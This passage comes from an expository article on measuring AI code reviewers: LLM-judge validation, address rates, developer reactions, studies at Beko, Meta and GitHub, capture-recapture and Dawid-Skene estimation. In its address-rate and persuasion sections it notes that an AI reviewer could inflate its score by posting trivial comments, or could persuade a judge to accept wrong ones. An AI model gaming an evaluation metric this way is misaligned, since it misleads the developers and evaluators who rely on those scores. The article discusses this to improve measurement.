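5. Test statistically whether ρ(judge) is greater than ρ(A) − ε. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the judge is than an expert.
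6. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The winning rate is the share of experts for whom the judge succeeds, and the judge passes if it is at least one half.

For example, suppose A calls a comment noise, while the judge and the other two experts call it a valid suggestion. The judge matches 2/2 of the other experts and A matches 0/2, so only the judge gets a point.

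The test in step 5 is a paired t-test. Let d be A's point minus the judge's point on each comment, with mean d̄ and standard deviation s over n comments. Then

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s/√n)

and a sufficiently negative value counts as a win for the judge.

The result depends heavily on ε. Pereira and colleagues found that the judge beat none of the three experts when ε was 0.2 or less, two at 0.3, and all three at 0.5. They conclude that substituting the judge for experts is justified when ε is at least 0.3, once the cost of expert time is counted.

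That result depends on a lenient setting. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 for experts, and a lower value when the experts often disagree. They found that nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset at settings above 0.3. This judge fails at the recommended setting, although that may be because 60 comments were too little data.

The published percentages imply that, surprisingly, the judge made most of its errors on comments where the experts were unanimous. It matched the majority on 26 of the 31 comments where the experts were split, but on only 17 of the 29 where they all agreed. Differences of opinion among the experts therefore can't explain most of its mistakes. Pereira and colleagues report that the most common error was to label a bug hit as a valid suggestion, which would make the detection rate too low but leave the usefulness rate unchanged.

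Results on other tasks suggest that evaluators should run a test like this each time. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a successor that does not need the same people to label every item. It replaces one human label per item with the judge's label and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a small margin. They tried 18 models on 20 datasets, none of them about code review, and the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations. Every text model passed at identifying the opinions in restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about persuasion.

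### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

A judge that fails the test can still be useful if the evaluator knows how often it is wrong. Suppose it accepts 90% of valid comments and 40% of invalid ones, and calls 70% of a system's comments valid. If the true share of valid comments is p, then

0.70 = 0.90p + 0.40(1 − p)

so p = (0.70 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40) = 0.60. Out of 1,000 comments, 600 are valid and the judge accepts 540 of them. It also accepts 160 of the 400 invalid ones, which makes 700. The general formula is

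p = (q − b) / (a − b)

where q is the share that the judge accepts, a its acceptance rate for valid comments and b its acceptance rate for invalid ones. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test.

The evaluator gets a and b by having developers label a sample of the comments. The sample has to come from the system under test, because the judge may be easier to fool with one system's comments than with another's. If a second system also has 70% of its comments accepted, but writes so persuasively that the judge accepts 55% of its invalid ones, its true rate is (0.70 − 0.55)/(0.90 − 0.55), or 43%. The two systems would have the same score from the judge even though their true rates are 17 points apart. Pereira and colleagues' 60 expert labels all concern GPT-5.2, so they can't safely be used to correct the other systems' scores.

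The formula gives a single number and doesn't say how far to trust it. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives a confidence interval as well. Suppose the judge labels N = 1,000 comments. Developers label n = 100 others, chosen at random from the same system's output, and the judge labels those too. The estimate is

(the judge's average on the 1,000) + (the average of human label minus judge's label on the 100)

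with 1 for valid and 0 for invalid. If the judge accepts 70% of the 1,000, and on the 100 the developers accept 60 and the judge 70, the estimate is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(V₁/N + V₂/n)

where V₁ is the variance of the judge's labels and V₂ the variance of the differences between human and judge. Both are 0.21 here, so the margin is 9.4 percentage points and the interval runs from about 51% to 69%. (Comments on the same pull request tend to resemble each other, so the real margin would be somewhat wider.)

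This interval is sound even if the judge is bad, provided the 100 comments are a random sample. But a bad judge adds very little. The 100 human labels alone would give a margin of 9.6 points, and the judge's work on 1,000 comments narrows it by only 0.2 points. A judge that accepted 95% of valid comments and 5% of invalid ones would reduce the margin to about 5.3 points, which would take about 320 human labels to achieve without a judge.

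### When the experts have no shared standard

All of these corrections pull the judge's score towards the human labels, which only helps if the humans apply the same standard. Suppose one developer counts any correct comment as valid and accepts 80% of them, while another wants only comments worth acting on and accepts 50%. The corrected estimate will be near 80% if the evaluator uses the first developer's labels and near 50% with the second's. Collecting more labels will narrow the interval around each estimate but not reduce the gap between the estimates.

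When two developers disagree about whether a review comment is valid, adding a third and taking a majority vote hides the disagreement, because the result depends on which view the third developer happens to hold. A better rubric resolves the disagreement only if it arose because the two developers understood "valid" differently.

The tests for judges have the same problem. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the labels are categories, a judge gets the highest possible score by always giving the majority answer, even when the minority is right. Omar and colleagues simulated a panel with a larger and a smaller group that held different views. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the panel.

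Passing the test means almost nothing when human agreement is very low. In the same simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1, on a scale that corrects for chance much as kappa does. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement across Pereira and colleagues' whole panel is probably above that level, but agreement between the two experts who agreed least is close to it.

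An evaluator can still ask a narrower, answerable question, such as what share of a company's senior developers would want to see a given comment. A random sample of those developers can provide the labels, and prediction-powered inference can give a valid confidence interval for the average. The result describes what those developers want, so a company with different priorities could get a different score for the same comments.

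## What developers do with the comments

Companies that run AI reviewers can collect developers' opinions without asking them to rate anything. The companies' software records whether a developer who receives a comment changes the code, replies, clicks a thumbs-down or does nothing.

| Measure | What the company logs | Does it count a bug that the AI reviewer never mentioned? |
|---|---|---|
| Address rate | Whether the author changed the code after a comment | No |
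| Reactions | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on comments | No |
| Comments marked wrong | Findings that a developer labels incorrect | No |
| Later bug fixes | Merged changes that the team had to repair or withdraw | Yes, if the bug surfaces and someone traces it |
| Remaining human review | What human reviewers still add after the AI reviewer | Yes, if a human notices it |

The first three measures score only the comments that were posted, so an AI reviewer that posted one excellent comment and missed twenty bugs could get a perfect score on all three.

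### What counts as addressed

The address rate is the share of review comments after which the author changes the code. At OpenAI, an AI reviewer trained as part of the coding system Codex checks every pull request. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report an address rate of 52.7% there in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*.

They don't explain how they decided that a change addressed a comment, and different rules can give different results. Zhang and colleagues wrote two sets of instructions for an LLM judge. One accepts even a partial overlap between a comment and a later fix. The other requires the code's author to acknowledge the comment with a word such as "done", or to change the code exactly as the comment suggested. Suppose the AI reviewer warns the online shop about the double charge, and the author only extends the wait from five seconds to ten. That might count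 as a success under the first rule, but probably not under the second.

Sometimes the AI reviewer itself decides whether a comment has been addressed. According to Anthropic's documentation page *code review*, a project can have the reviewer run again whenever the author uploads new code, and that run closes the discussion of any issue the author has fixed. An address rate based on closed discussions would therefore depend on the reviewer's own opinion of what was fixed.

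Even a perfect rule would mix the quality of the comments with the habits of the authors. Let p be the share of comments that are correct, f the share of correct comments that authors act on, and w the share of wrong comments that they act on. Then

address rate = p × f + (1 − p) × w

If 60% of comments are correct, and authors act on 80% of the correct ones and 12.5% of the wrong ones, the address rate is 53%. It is also 53% if 90% of comments are correct but hurried authors act on 55% of the correct ones and 35% of the wrong ones.

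This makes it hard to interpret OpenAI's comparison of comments on AI-written and human-written code. Developers changed the code after 46% of comments on pull requests that Codex had written entirely, and after 53% of comments on human-written ones. The comments on Codex's code may have been less accurate, or developers may have acted on fewer of the correct ones, perhaps because they cared less about code they hadn't written. In the first example above, the rate would fall to 46% if developers acted on 68% of correct comments instead of 80%.

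Trębacz and colleagues make the comparison to learn whether the model overlooks its own mistakes, since the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. They conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both groups of pull requests, though they acknowledge that the groups differ. However, an overlooked mistake produces no comment, so it can't affect the address rate. They report that the reviewer commented on 36% of the Codex-written pull requests but give no matching figure for human-written ones. In a separate experiment with known bugs, which can detect omissions, they found that the reviewer's recall was lower on Codex's code.

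### What a comment is worth

The address rate treats a warning about a double charge and a complaint about a name as equals. Trębacz and colleagues instead want their reviewer to post the comments with the highest expected value:

V = P(correct) × S − H − P(incorrect) × F

Here S is the cost that a correct comment saves, H the cost of having a person check the comment, and F the damage done by a false alarm. OpenAI hasn't published the values it uses, so the figures below are invented and measured in minutes of developers' time:

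| Comment | P(correct) | S | H | F | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible double charge | 60% | 300 | 10 | 20 | +162 |
| Unclear name | 95% | 2 | 3 | 20 | −2.1 |

For the double charge, the calculation is 0.6 × 300 − 10 − 0.4 × 20 = 162. A comment is worth posting if P(correct) is greater than (H + F)/(S + F). This threshold is 30/320, or about 9%, for the double charge. For the name, it is 23/22, which is more than 1, so that comment isn't worth posting even if it is certain to be correct.

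The address rate could easily rank these comments the other way round, since most authors will change a name if it takes only ten seconds. An AI reviewer could therefore raise its address rate by posting more trivial comments. One safeguard is to report the rate separately for each kind of comment. *What Types of Code Review Comments Do Developers Most Frequently Resolve?* (2025) did this at the software company Atlassian, using an LLM judge to sort comments into readability, bugs, maintainability, design and "no issue".

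OpenAI's formula also has a gap, because it gives a value of zero to saying nothing, even when the reviewer has missed the double charge. Trębacz and colleagues accept somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* takes a similar view and reports that GitHub's AI reviewer makes no comments in 29% of reviews. Measures based on comments leave out those reviews, whether the code was clean or the reviewer missed something.

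### Reactions and comments marked wrong

GitHub tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as well as whether authors resolve the reported issues before merging. When it switched to a more advanced model, the rate of positive feedback rose by 6%, although reviews took 16% longer. OpenAI reports that over 80% of reactions to its reviewer's comments were positive.

Neither company gives the share of comments that received a reaction. Suppose developers react to 200 of 10,000 comments, and 160 of those reactions are positive. The approval rate is 80%, but the share of all comments that developers liked could be anywhere from 1.6% to 99.6%, because nobody knows what they thought of the other 9,800. The reactions are useful for comparing two versions of a reviewer, provided developers are equally inclined to react to comments from both.

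Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026), the announcement of its AI reviewer, reports that engineers marked less than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. Anthropic takes this as a sign that engineers largely agree with the reviewer.

An unmarked finding isn't confirmed, though. The engineer may have fixed the problem, agreed with the finding but postponed the work, decided it was wrong without marking it, or never read it. Skipping findings is tempting on a large change. Anthropic reports that 84% of pull requests with over 1,000 changed lines received findings, with an average of 7.5 issues.

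If engineers mark a share k of the wrong findings, and never mark a correct one by mistake, then

share of findings that are wrong = share marked wrong / k

When engineers mark 1% of findings as wrong, the share that is actually wrong is 2% if they mark half of the wrong findings, but 20% if they mark one in twenty. Anthropic doesn't publish the fraction of wrong findings that engineers mark. It could estimate the share that is actually wrong by having engineers examine a random sample of a few hundred unmarked findings.

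Anthropic also reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the reviewer. This increase doesn't show how much of the feedback was right.

### 2,604 comments at Beko

The home appliance company Beko requires its developers to record a decision on every comment, which should avoid the problem of comments that get no response. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) describes how Beko adapted Qodo's open-source reviewer and ran it on a GPT-4 model. By June 2024, Beko had introduced the reviewer in 22 code repositories. Developers could not merge a pull request until every comment had a final status.

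Karakaya, Torun and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Automated Evaluation for Code Review Bots in Practice*, used these decisions to test whether a language model could tell which comments were useful. They treated the 1,733 comments that developers had labelled "fixed" as useful and the 871 labelled "wontFix" as not useful. They left out comments without a final decision and those labelled "closed", which developers had not acted on for other reasons, such as workflow.

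They compared two automated evaluation methods that used the same criteria. G-Eval has the model follow a structured scoring procedure based on a rubric, while the other method instructs it to act as a judge. Each method gave either a yes/no verdict or a score from 0 to 4, where any score of 1 or more counted as useful. The model received the comment, the code change, and the pull request's title and description, but not the project's guidelines or earlier discussions.

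The table shows how often each version agreed with the developers' labels:

| Model | G-Eval, yes/no | G-Eval, 0–4 | Plain judge, yes/no | Plain judge, 0–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 59% | 44% | 58% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48% | 62% | 57% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51% | 57% | 53% | 55% |

Karakaya and colleagues call this moderate agreement, which overstates it. Since 67% of the comments are labelled "fixed", a program that rated every comment useful would have matched the labels more often than any of the twelve versions.

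They also report the Matthews correlation coefficient for the three models in the second column. It uses all four cells of the table of true and false positives and negatives:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A value of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no relationship between verdicts and labels. The results were −0.002 for GPT-5.2, −0.059 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.011 for Gemini. GPT-4.1-mini, which had the highest agreement, called 90% of the fixed comments useful. The published figures imply that it also called about 93% of the wontFix comments useful.

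Karakaya and colleagues suggest that the 0–4 scale did better because it lets a model express borderline cases. Agreement by chance is a simpler explanation. Most of the labels are "useful", and the 0–4 version accepts a comment with a score of just 1, which means "low usefulness". Someone who guessed at random and said "useful" 35% of the time would score about 45%, and someone who said it 78% of the time would score about 59%. GPT-5.2 got those two scores with G-Eval.

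The failure could lie with the judges or with the labels. To find out what the labels meant, Karakaya and colleagues interviewed a director of software engineering at Beko. The director said that developers may choose wontFix very quickly because "the priority is often getting the change into production". Developers also know about safeguards elsewhere in the system, the director added, and sometimes accept a rare failure on purpose. A judge given only the code change has none of this information.

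This was one interview at one company, and each judge assessed each comment only once. The study also did not have independent engineers re-examine a sample of the wontFix comments, say 100, to find out how many were wrong. The results therefore show that these judges could not predict what Beko's developers did, but not whether the judges were bad at recognising a correct comment.

### Good advice ignored, bad advice followed

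A developer at the online shop could have good reasons not to fix the threads. The sale may start tomorrow, another team may own that code, or the company may plan to replace the payment system next month. In each case, the log would record a correct comment as a failure.

The opposite mistake, counting an unnecessary comment as a success, is harder to notice. Suppose the AI reviewer asks for a check that an order isn't empty, although an earlier function already rejects empty orders. The developer can add the check in a minute, while arguing might take ten, so the developer adds it. This is particularly likely if, as at Beko, nobody can merge until every comment has a final status. The log then records a success, and the redundant check causes no failure that would reveal the mistake.

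Help Net Security describes a similar false alarm from GitHub's tests. An AI reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing, but a file outside the proposed change already handled that case. In GitHub's more expensive settings, another AI reviewer looks for such evidence and can drop the warning before a developer sees it.

Coding agents make developers more likely to follow comments unnecessarily, because an agent can apply a comment without anyone deciding whether it is right. OpenAI notes that Codex often helped authors make the changes behind its 52.7% figure. GitHub lets developers apply suggested fixes in batches. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* (2026), developers can also use GitHub's Agent Merge feature to let an agent address reviewers' feedback and complete the merge.

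If an agent has instructions to resolve every comment, the address rate will approach 100% regardless of the comments' quality. In the formula above, f and w are then both close to 1, so the rate barely depends on p. Even if the agent is allowed to refuse comments, its acceptance of one is weak confirmation when it runs on the same model as the reviewer, because the two may share the same misconception.

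Agents can also keep comments out of the record. @IT's *「AIが書いたコードはAIにレビューさせる」 GitHub Copilot コーディングエージェントがアップデート* (2026) reports that GitHub's coding agent now has GitHub's AI reviewer check its work, then revises it before opening a pull request. A log that begins when the pull request opens misses those comments. It records only comments on what remains after that first review, so the address rate could change even if the reviewer stays the same.

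These problems are growing with the use of agents. More than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to Free Press Journal's *GitHub Launches Copilot Fusion, Claims To Offer Cheaper AI Coding*. A company can limit these problems by logging who made each change and by reporting separate address rates for comments that people chose to act on and comments that agents acted on automatically.

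### Bugs that surface after merging

Later bug fixes are a better measure in one important respect, because they include bugs the AI reviewer never mentioned. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged pull requests later needed a bug fix, which they take as a sign that the reviewer is catching real defects. They give no numbers, and other things, such as the model that wrote the code, may have changed over the same period.

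*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) reports that RADAR, Meta's system for automatically reviewing and merging low-risk changes, reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. RADAR-reviewed changes had to be reversed one third as often as other changes and caused production incidents (failures in the live service) one fiftieth as often.

These ratios mostly don't measure how good the reviewer is, because RADAR selects safe changes. It applies eligibility rules and a machine-learned risk score before a language model reviews the code. Suppose incidents follow 1 in 5,000 low-risk changes and 1 in 100 others, no matter who reviews them. Sending all the low-risk changes to RADAR would then produce a ratio of 1/50 even if its language model approved everything.

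The ratios are still reassuring about the system as a whole, including how it selects changes. To learn about the review itself, Meta could take the changes with risk scores between the 25th and 50th percentiles and compare their incident rates before and after it raised the limit from the 25th to the 50th. These changes needed other review before the switch and became eligible for RADAR afterwards, so this would be a much fairer comparison than the one between RADAR's changes and all others.

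### What human reviewers still find

GitHub uses a measure called production recall, which depends on how much human review a pull request still needs after the AI reviewer has finished. Accounts of GitHub's test don't give the exact formula. A simple version would divide the number of issues the AI reviewer found by the total that it and the human reviewers found. If the AI reviewer found six issues and people then found another four, its production recall would be 60%.

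This captures some of the bugs that the AI reviewer missed, without requiring anyone to compile a list. But it assumes that people look as carefully as before. If they trust the AI reviewer and read quickly, they may find only two of the four remaining issues. Production recall then rises to 75%, even though the AI reviewer hasn't improved and two more bugs have reached customers. Trębacz and colleagues warn about this over-reliance, where a team treats a clean review as a guarantee.

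GitHub used production recall to test whether several independent runs of its AI reviewer, combined into one review, would do better than a single run. The change had already improved its scores on ReviewBench. Help Net Security reports these results relative to the existing reviewer:

- The share of comments that prompted a code change, as judged by an AI model, rose by 8%.
- Production recall rose by 13.6%.
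- The cost per review fell by 8%.

The percentages are relative, so if half of the old reviewer's comments had prompted a change, an 8% rise would bring the share to 54%. Comments also shifted from minor suggestions towards moderate and critical issues, which makes it less likely that the reviewer just picked easier issues. The improvement on both measures is encouraging, because a reviewer can usually raise one at the expense of the other by making fewer or more comments. But an AI judge decided which comments had prompted a change, and less careful human review could account for some of the rise in recall.

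GitHub has since tested three versions of its reviewer. It estimates that Lite catches 57% of issues at a median cost of $0.19 per review, Balanced 61% at $1.18, and Max 67% at $7.90. Help Net Security reports that the experiments with Lite and Balanced covered 1.4 million pull requests, some from outside the company, while the test of Max used 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft. Part of Max's advantage could therefore come from differences in the code or in the people who reviewed it.

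### What a randomised comparison adds

In a randomised comparison, chance decides which pull requests get the new reviewer. With enough pull requests, the two groups will contain similar shares of risky changes, agent-written code and hurried authors. Any difference in outcomes beyond what chance would produce then comes from the reviewer. Randomising would solve the problem with Meta's ratios. Help Net Security mentions a "production control" in its account of GitHub's combined reviews but doesn't say whether GitHub assigned pull requests to it at random.

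A perfectly run randomised experiment can still give a misleading result if the outcome measure is bad. If the new reviewer writes more persuasive comments, authors may follow more of its wrong advice, which would raise the address rate. Random assignment therefore works best with an outcome that doesn't depend on comments, such as later bug fixes.

Measuring whether a better reviewer reduces later bug fixes requires a lot of data. Suppose 5% of merged pull requests later need a bug fix and a better reviewer would reduce this to 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an experiment needs about 6,700 pull requests in each group. GitHub could easily collect that many, but a company of Beko's size might need months. An experiment that assigned whole teams instead of single pull requests would need more, because changes by the same team tend to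 resemble each other. Assigning teams may still be the better design, since a developer who has seen the new reviewer's comments may write or review code differently on pull requests in the other group.

OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub measured products that they sell, so their figures have the same weakness as vendors' benchmarks. The Beko study is more independent, since most of its authors work at Bilkent University and Beko doesn't sell the reviewer, but it had no comparison group. An outside team could run a randomised trial at a company like Beko and have engineers give blinded ratings to a sample of the comments. The trial could measure whether the comments were right and whether fewer bugs reached customers.

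## Estimating accuracy from agreement between reviewers

Labels, blinded ratings and randomised trials all take money and engineers' time. Statisticians have developed cheaper methods that use no labels. These methods estimate how often reviewers are right, or how much they have missed, from how closely they agree. Most of them assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently. ALERT-BENCH has labels, so researchers can use it to test that assumption.

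### Counting the bugs that nobody found

Capture-recapture comes from ecology. A biologist catches some fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back, then sees what share of a second catch carries the mark. The same calculation works for bugs. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 bugs in a large pull request, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's bugs. If that reviewer also found half of all the bugs, there must be 20. In general,

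N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each reviewer found and m is the number they both found. The two reviewers found 16 different bugs between them, so about four remain.

The formula works only if every reported bug is real. If each reviewer also raised four false alarms that the other did not, and nobody checked them, the estimate would be 16 × 14/6, or about 37.

The method also assumes that every bug is equally likely to be found, but some are much easier to spot than others. Suppose two reviewers check a pull request with ten obvious bugs, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and ten subtle ones, which each reviewer has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each reviewer finds ten bugs, and 8.2 of them are on both lists. The estimated total is then about 12, when the true total is 20.

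Software engineers have used capture-recapture to decide whether to keep inspecting a document. According to *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), capture-recapture was more accurate than methods that extrapolate from the pattern of defects found so far, but it needs at least four inspectors to give suitable results. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) cites a systematic review in which the most effective versions allowed either the bugs to differ in difficulty or the reviewers to differ in skill.

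Chao's estimator, for example, allows for differences in difficulty:

N = D + f₁² / (2f₂)

Here D is the number of different bugs found, f₁ is the number that exactly one reviewer found, and f₂ is the number that exactly two found. With four reviewers in the example above, the formula gives about 18, which is closer to 20 but still too low.

### Estimating accuracy from votes

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 for a related problem, in which several reviewers label the same items and nobody knows the right labels. Their model assumes that each item has one true label and that each reviewer has fixed error rates. It also assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true label is fixed, one reviewer's mistake makes another's no more likely. The estimation has four steps:

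1. Take the majority vote on each item as its provisional label.
2. Compare each reviewer's labels with the provisional ones to estimate that reviewer's error rates, and count how common each label is.
3. Use these estimates to work out the probability of each label for each item. Reliable reviewers now count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the provisional labels, until the numbers stop changing.

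Suppose reviewers A, B and C label 100 comments as valid or invalid. For simplicity, assume half the comments are valid and each reviewer is equally accurate on valid and invalid ones. All three agree on 51 comments, A is outvoted on 11, B on 15 and C on 23.

The first round assumes the majority is always right, which puts the three reviewers' accuracies at 89%, 85% and 77%. At those accuracies, A has a 30% chance of being right when outvoted, so the next round gives A partial credit for the 11 comments where that happened. The estimates eventually settle at 90%, 80% and 70%.

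A shortcut confirms this. If errors are independent, then for any two reviewers with accuracies a and b,

2 × (share of items they agree on) − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

A and B agree on 74 of 100 comments, A and C on 66, and B and C on 62. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. If a is A's accuracy, then (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, which gives an accuracy of 90%.

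The same votes would also fit reviewers who are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so the evaluator has to assume that reviewers are mostly right.

A more serious problem for code review is that the method produces accuracy estimates even when no true label exists. If C applies a stricter standard than A and B, the estimates will show C as inaccurate.

### Two tests in two populations

Two reviewers aren't enough for the Dawid-Skene model. Each has two unknown error rates, and the share of valid comments is also unknown. That makes five unknowns, but the counts of how the two reviewers voted give only three independent equations.

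Hui and Walter avoided this problem for diagnostic tests in 1980 by adding a second population. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out their three assumptions. The disease must be more common in one population than in the other, the tests must work equally well in both, and the tests' results must be independent of each other among animals with the disease and among animals without it. Two tests then provide six facts from which to estimate six unknowns.

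For code review, the tests could be two AI judges and the populations could be comments from two projects. Suppose the judges label 100 comments from each project:

| | Both accept | Only judge 1 accepts | Only judge 2 accepts | Neither accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 44 | 18 | 8 | 30 |
| Project 2 | 16 | 18 | 8 | 58 |

Let p be a project's share of valid comments, and let each judge accept a share a of valid comments and b of invalid ones. The share of comments that both accept is then

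a₁a₂p + b₁b₂(1 − p)

and the other columns have similar formulas. If the judges do better than chance, only one solution fits both rows. Judge 1 accepts 90% of valid comments and 20% of invalid ones, judge 2 accepts 80% and 10%, and the projects have 60% and 20% valid comments.

Real judges may not work equally well on both projects, especially if one uses an unusual programming language. The assumption that their errors are independent is also doubtful. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that medical tests often err together because they measure the same substance, or because all of them do better on severe cases. Two AI judges may likewise err together because they have similar training data, or because both do better on glaring mistakes.

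The method can still be worth using. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates, but they were still much better than estimates made by treating one imperfect test as the truth. An evaluator who uses a single AI judge as an answer key is treating an imperfect test as the truth in the same way.

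### Verdicts that should not change

A consistency check needs only one reviewer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposes them for chess positions, forecasts and other cases where a right answer exists but is hard to verify. In the simplest kind, the evaluator makes a change to the input that should not affect the answer. Renaming a variable inside the shop's payment function doesn't affect whether it charges customers twice, so an AI reviewer that reports the double charge before the change should also report it afterwards.

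If a reviewer gives two different verdicts on the same case, at least one must be wrong. A reviewer whose yes/no verdicts change in 20% of cases therefore has an average error rate of at least 10%. Consistency doesn't set an upper limit on the error rate, because a reviewer that approves everything is perfectly consistent but can still often be wrong.

To find out how often consistent answers are wrong, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 finance questions with known answers. They made ten kinds of change, such as reordering the options or adding irrelevant text, with three altered versions of the question for each kind. They counted a set of answers as consistent if it scored at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1:

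| | Cases | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 20,792 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 2,378 | 801 | 33.7% |

Consistent answers were much more reliable, but they were so common that they included 60% of the errors. In 78% of those errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version, so asking again would not have revealed these mistakes. The same question can appear under several kinds of change, so a single repeated mistake may count many times.

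### Five approaches and 225 attacks

Tsegai and colleagues ran all five approaches on the same alerts, which makes it possible to compare their mistakes. Their published figures imply these counts for the 225 attack alerts:

| Approach | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 | 40.4% |
| Self-Refine | 115 | 51.1% |
| ReAct | 116 | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | 122 | 54.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 158 | 70.2% |
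| Total | 602 | |

If the approaches made their mistakes independently, the expected numbers would be:

- missed by all five: 225 × 0.404 × 0.511 × 0.516 × 0.542 × 0.702 = 9.1
- caught by all five: 225 × 0.596 × 0.489 × 0.484 × 0.458 × 0.298 = 4.3

The conclusion holds however the 602 misses were divided among the approaches. If the approaches missed alerts independently, the expected numbers would be at most 9.9 alerts missed by all and at most 4.9 caught by all. Tsegai and colleagues report 26 and 32, far too many to be due to chance.

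This also shows how badly capture-recapture can underestimate the number of missed attacks. Together, the approaches caught 199 of the attacks. Suppose an evaluator knew those 199 were real but had no other labels. The five-reviewer version of the method estimates the total as the N at which independent reviewers would be expected to miss N − 199 attacks. This gives about 204, so the evaluator would conclude that about five attacks had been missed, when the actual number was 26.

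The overlap has two possible causes. The approaches may share weaknesses, since they all use GPT-4.1 and Self-Consistency consists of three ReAct investigations. Some attacks may also be harder to recognise than others. Twenty of the 26 attacks that every approach missed were WordPress scans, and no approach caught more than half of the WordPress scans.

We can check whether attack type explains all of the overlap. The highest recall of any approach was 68.3% on attempts to guess directory names and 50% on WordPress scans. If all five approaches had matched those rates and made independent mistakes within each type, about 19 directory-guessing attempts and 3 WordPress scans would have been caught by all five. The five remaining attacks could add at most one more, because Direct-Prompt caught only one of them. That gives a total of about 23, but all five approaches actually caught 32 of the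 same attacks. Attack type therefore probably explains some of the overlap but not all of it, although alerts of the same type can also differ in difficulty.

Difficulty also depends on how a system investigates. AIDA, which uses the same model and search tools, caught 23 of the 26 attacks. GPT-4.1 could therefore catch most of them, but the five approaches failed in the same way. Running these approaches again with another company's model would help to separate the causes. If the second model missed mostly different attacks, GPT-4.1's weaknesses would be the more likely explanation.

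### Which way the estimates go wrong

When reviewers tend to miss the same things, whatever the cause, the estimates are wrong in predictable directions:

| Estimate | Effect of shared mistakes |
|---|---|
| Total number of bugs, from capture-recapture | Too low |
| Each reviewer's recall, from capture-recapture | Too high |
| Accuracy of reviewers who share mistakes, from Dawid-Skene | Usually too high |
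| Accuracy of a reviewer who doesn't share them, from Dawid-Skene | Often too low |
| Chance that a unanimous verdict is right | Too high |

Suppose three judges are each 70% accurate, but A and B always give the same verdict because they run on the same model. C makes its mistakes independently and agrees with each of them on 58% of comments. The shortcut formula then estimates that A and B are 100% accurate and C is 58% accurate. The agreement between A and B raises their estimates and lowers C's, even though C is the only judge that adds any information.

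Knowing each judge's true error rates is not enough to combine their labels correctly when the judges are correlated. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three judges, two of them closely correlated. In this example, a calculation that uses the true error rates but assumes the judges are independent chooses the opposite label from the correct calculation.

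Capture-recapture can also overestimate the number of bugs. If a company tells one AI reviewer to look for security flaws and another to look for slow code, their lists will hardly overlap, and the estimate will be much too high.

*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues that unless judges' errors are independent, votes alone can only narrow a judge's accuracy to a range. For example, if two judges disagree on 30% of yes/no labels, one of them is wrong each time, so their error rates must add up to at least 30%. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses this kind of logic to detect unreliable judges. The logic holds even when judges' errors are correlated, but it requires each item to have a right answer.

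### Different models, similar mistakes

Models from different companies may not give independent opinions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models and found that when two both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. That baseline is somewhat low, because even independent models would tend to pick the more tempting wrong option. But the more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

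Shared mistakes also distort scores from an LLM judge. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers as the answer key inflated the scores of weaker models, because mistakes they shared with that model counted as correct.

Researchers often summarise correlated errors as an effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

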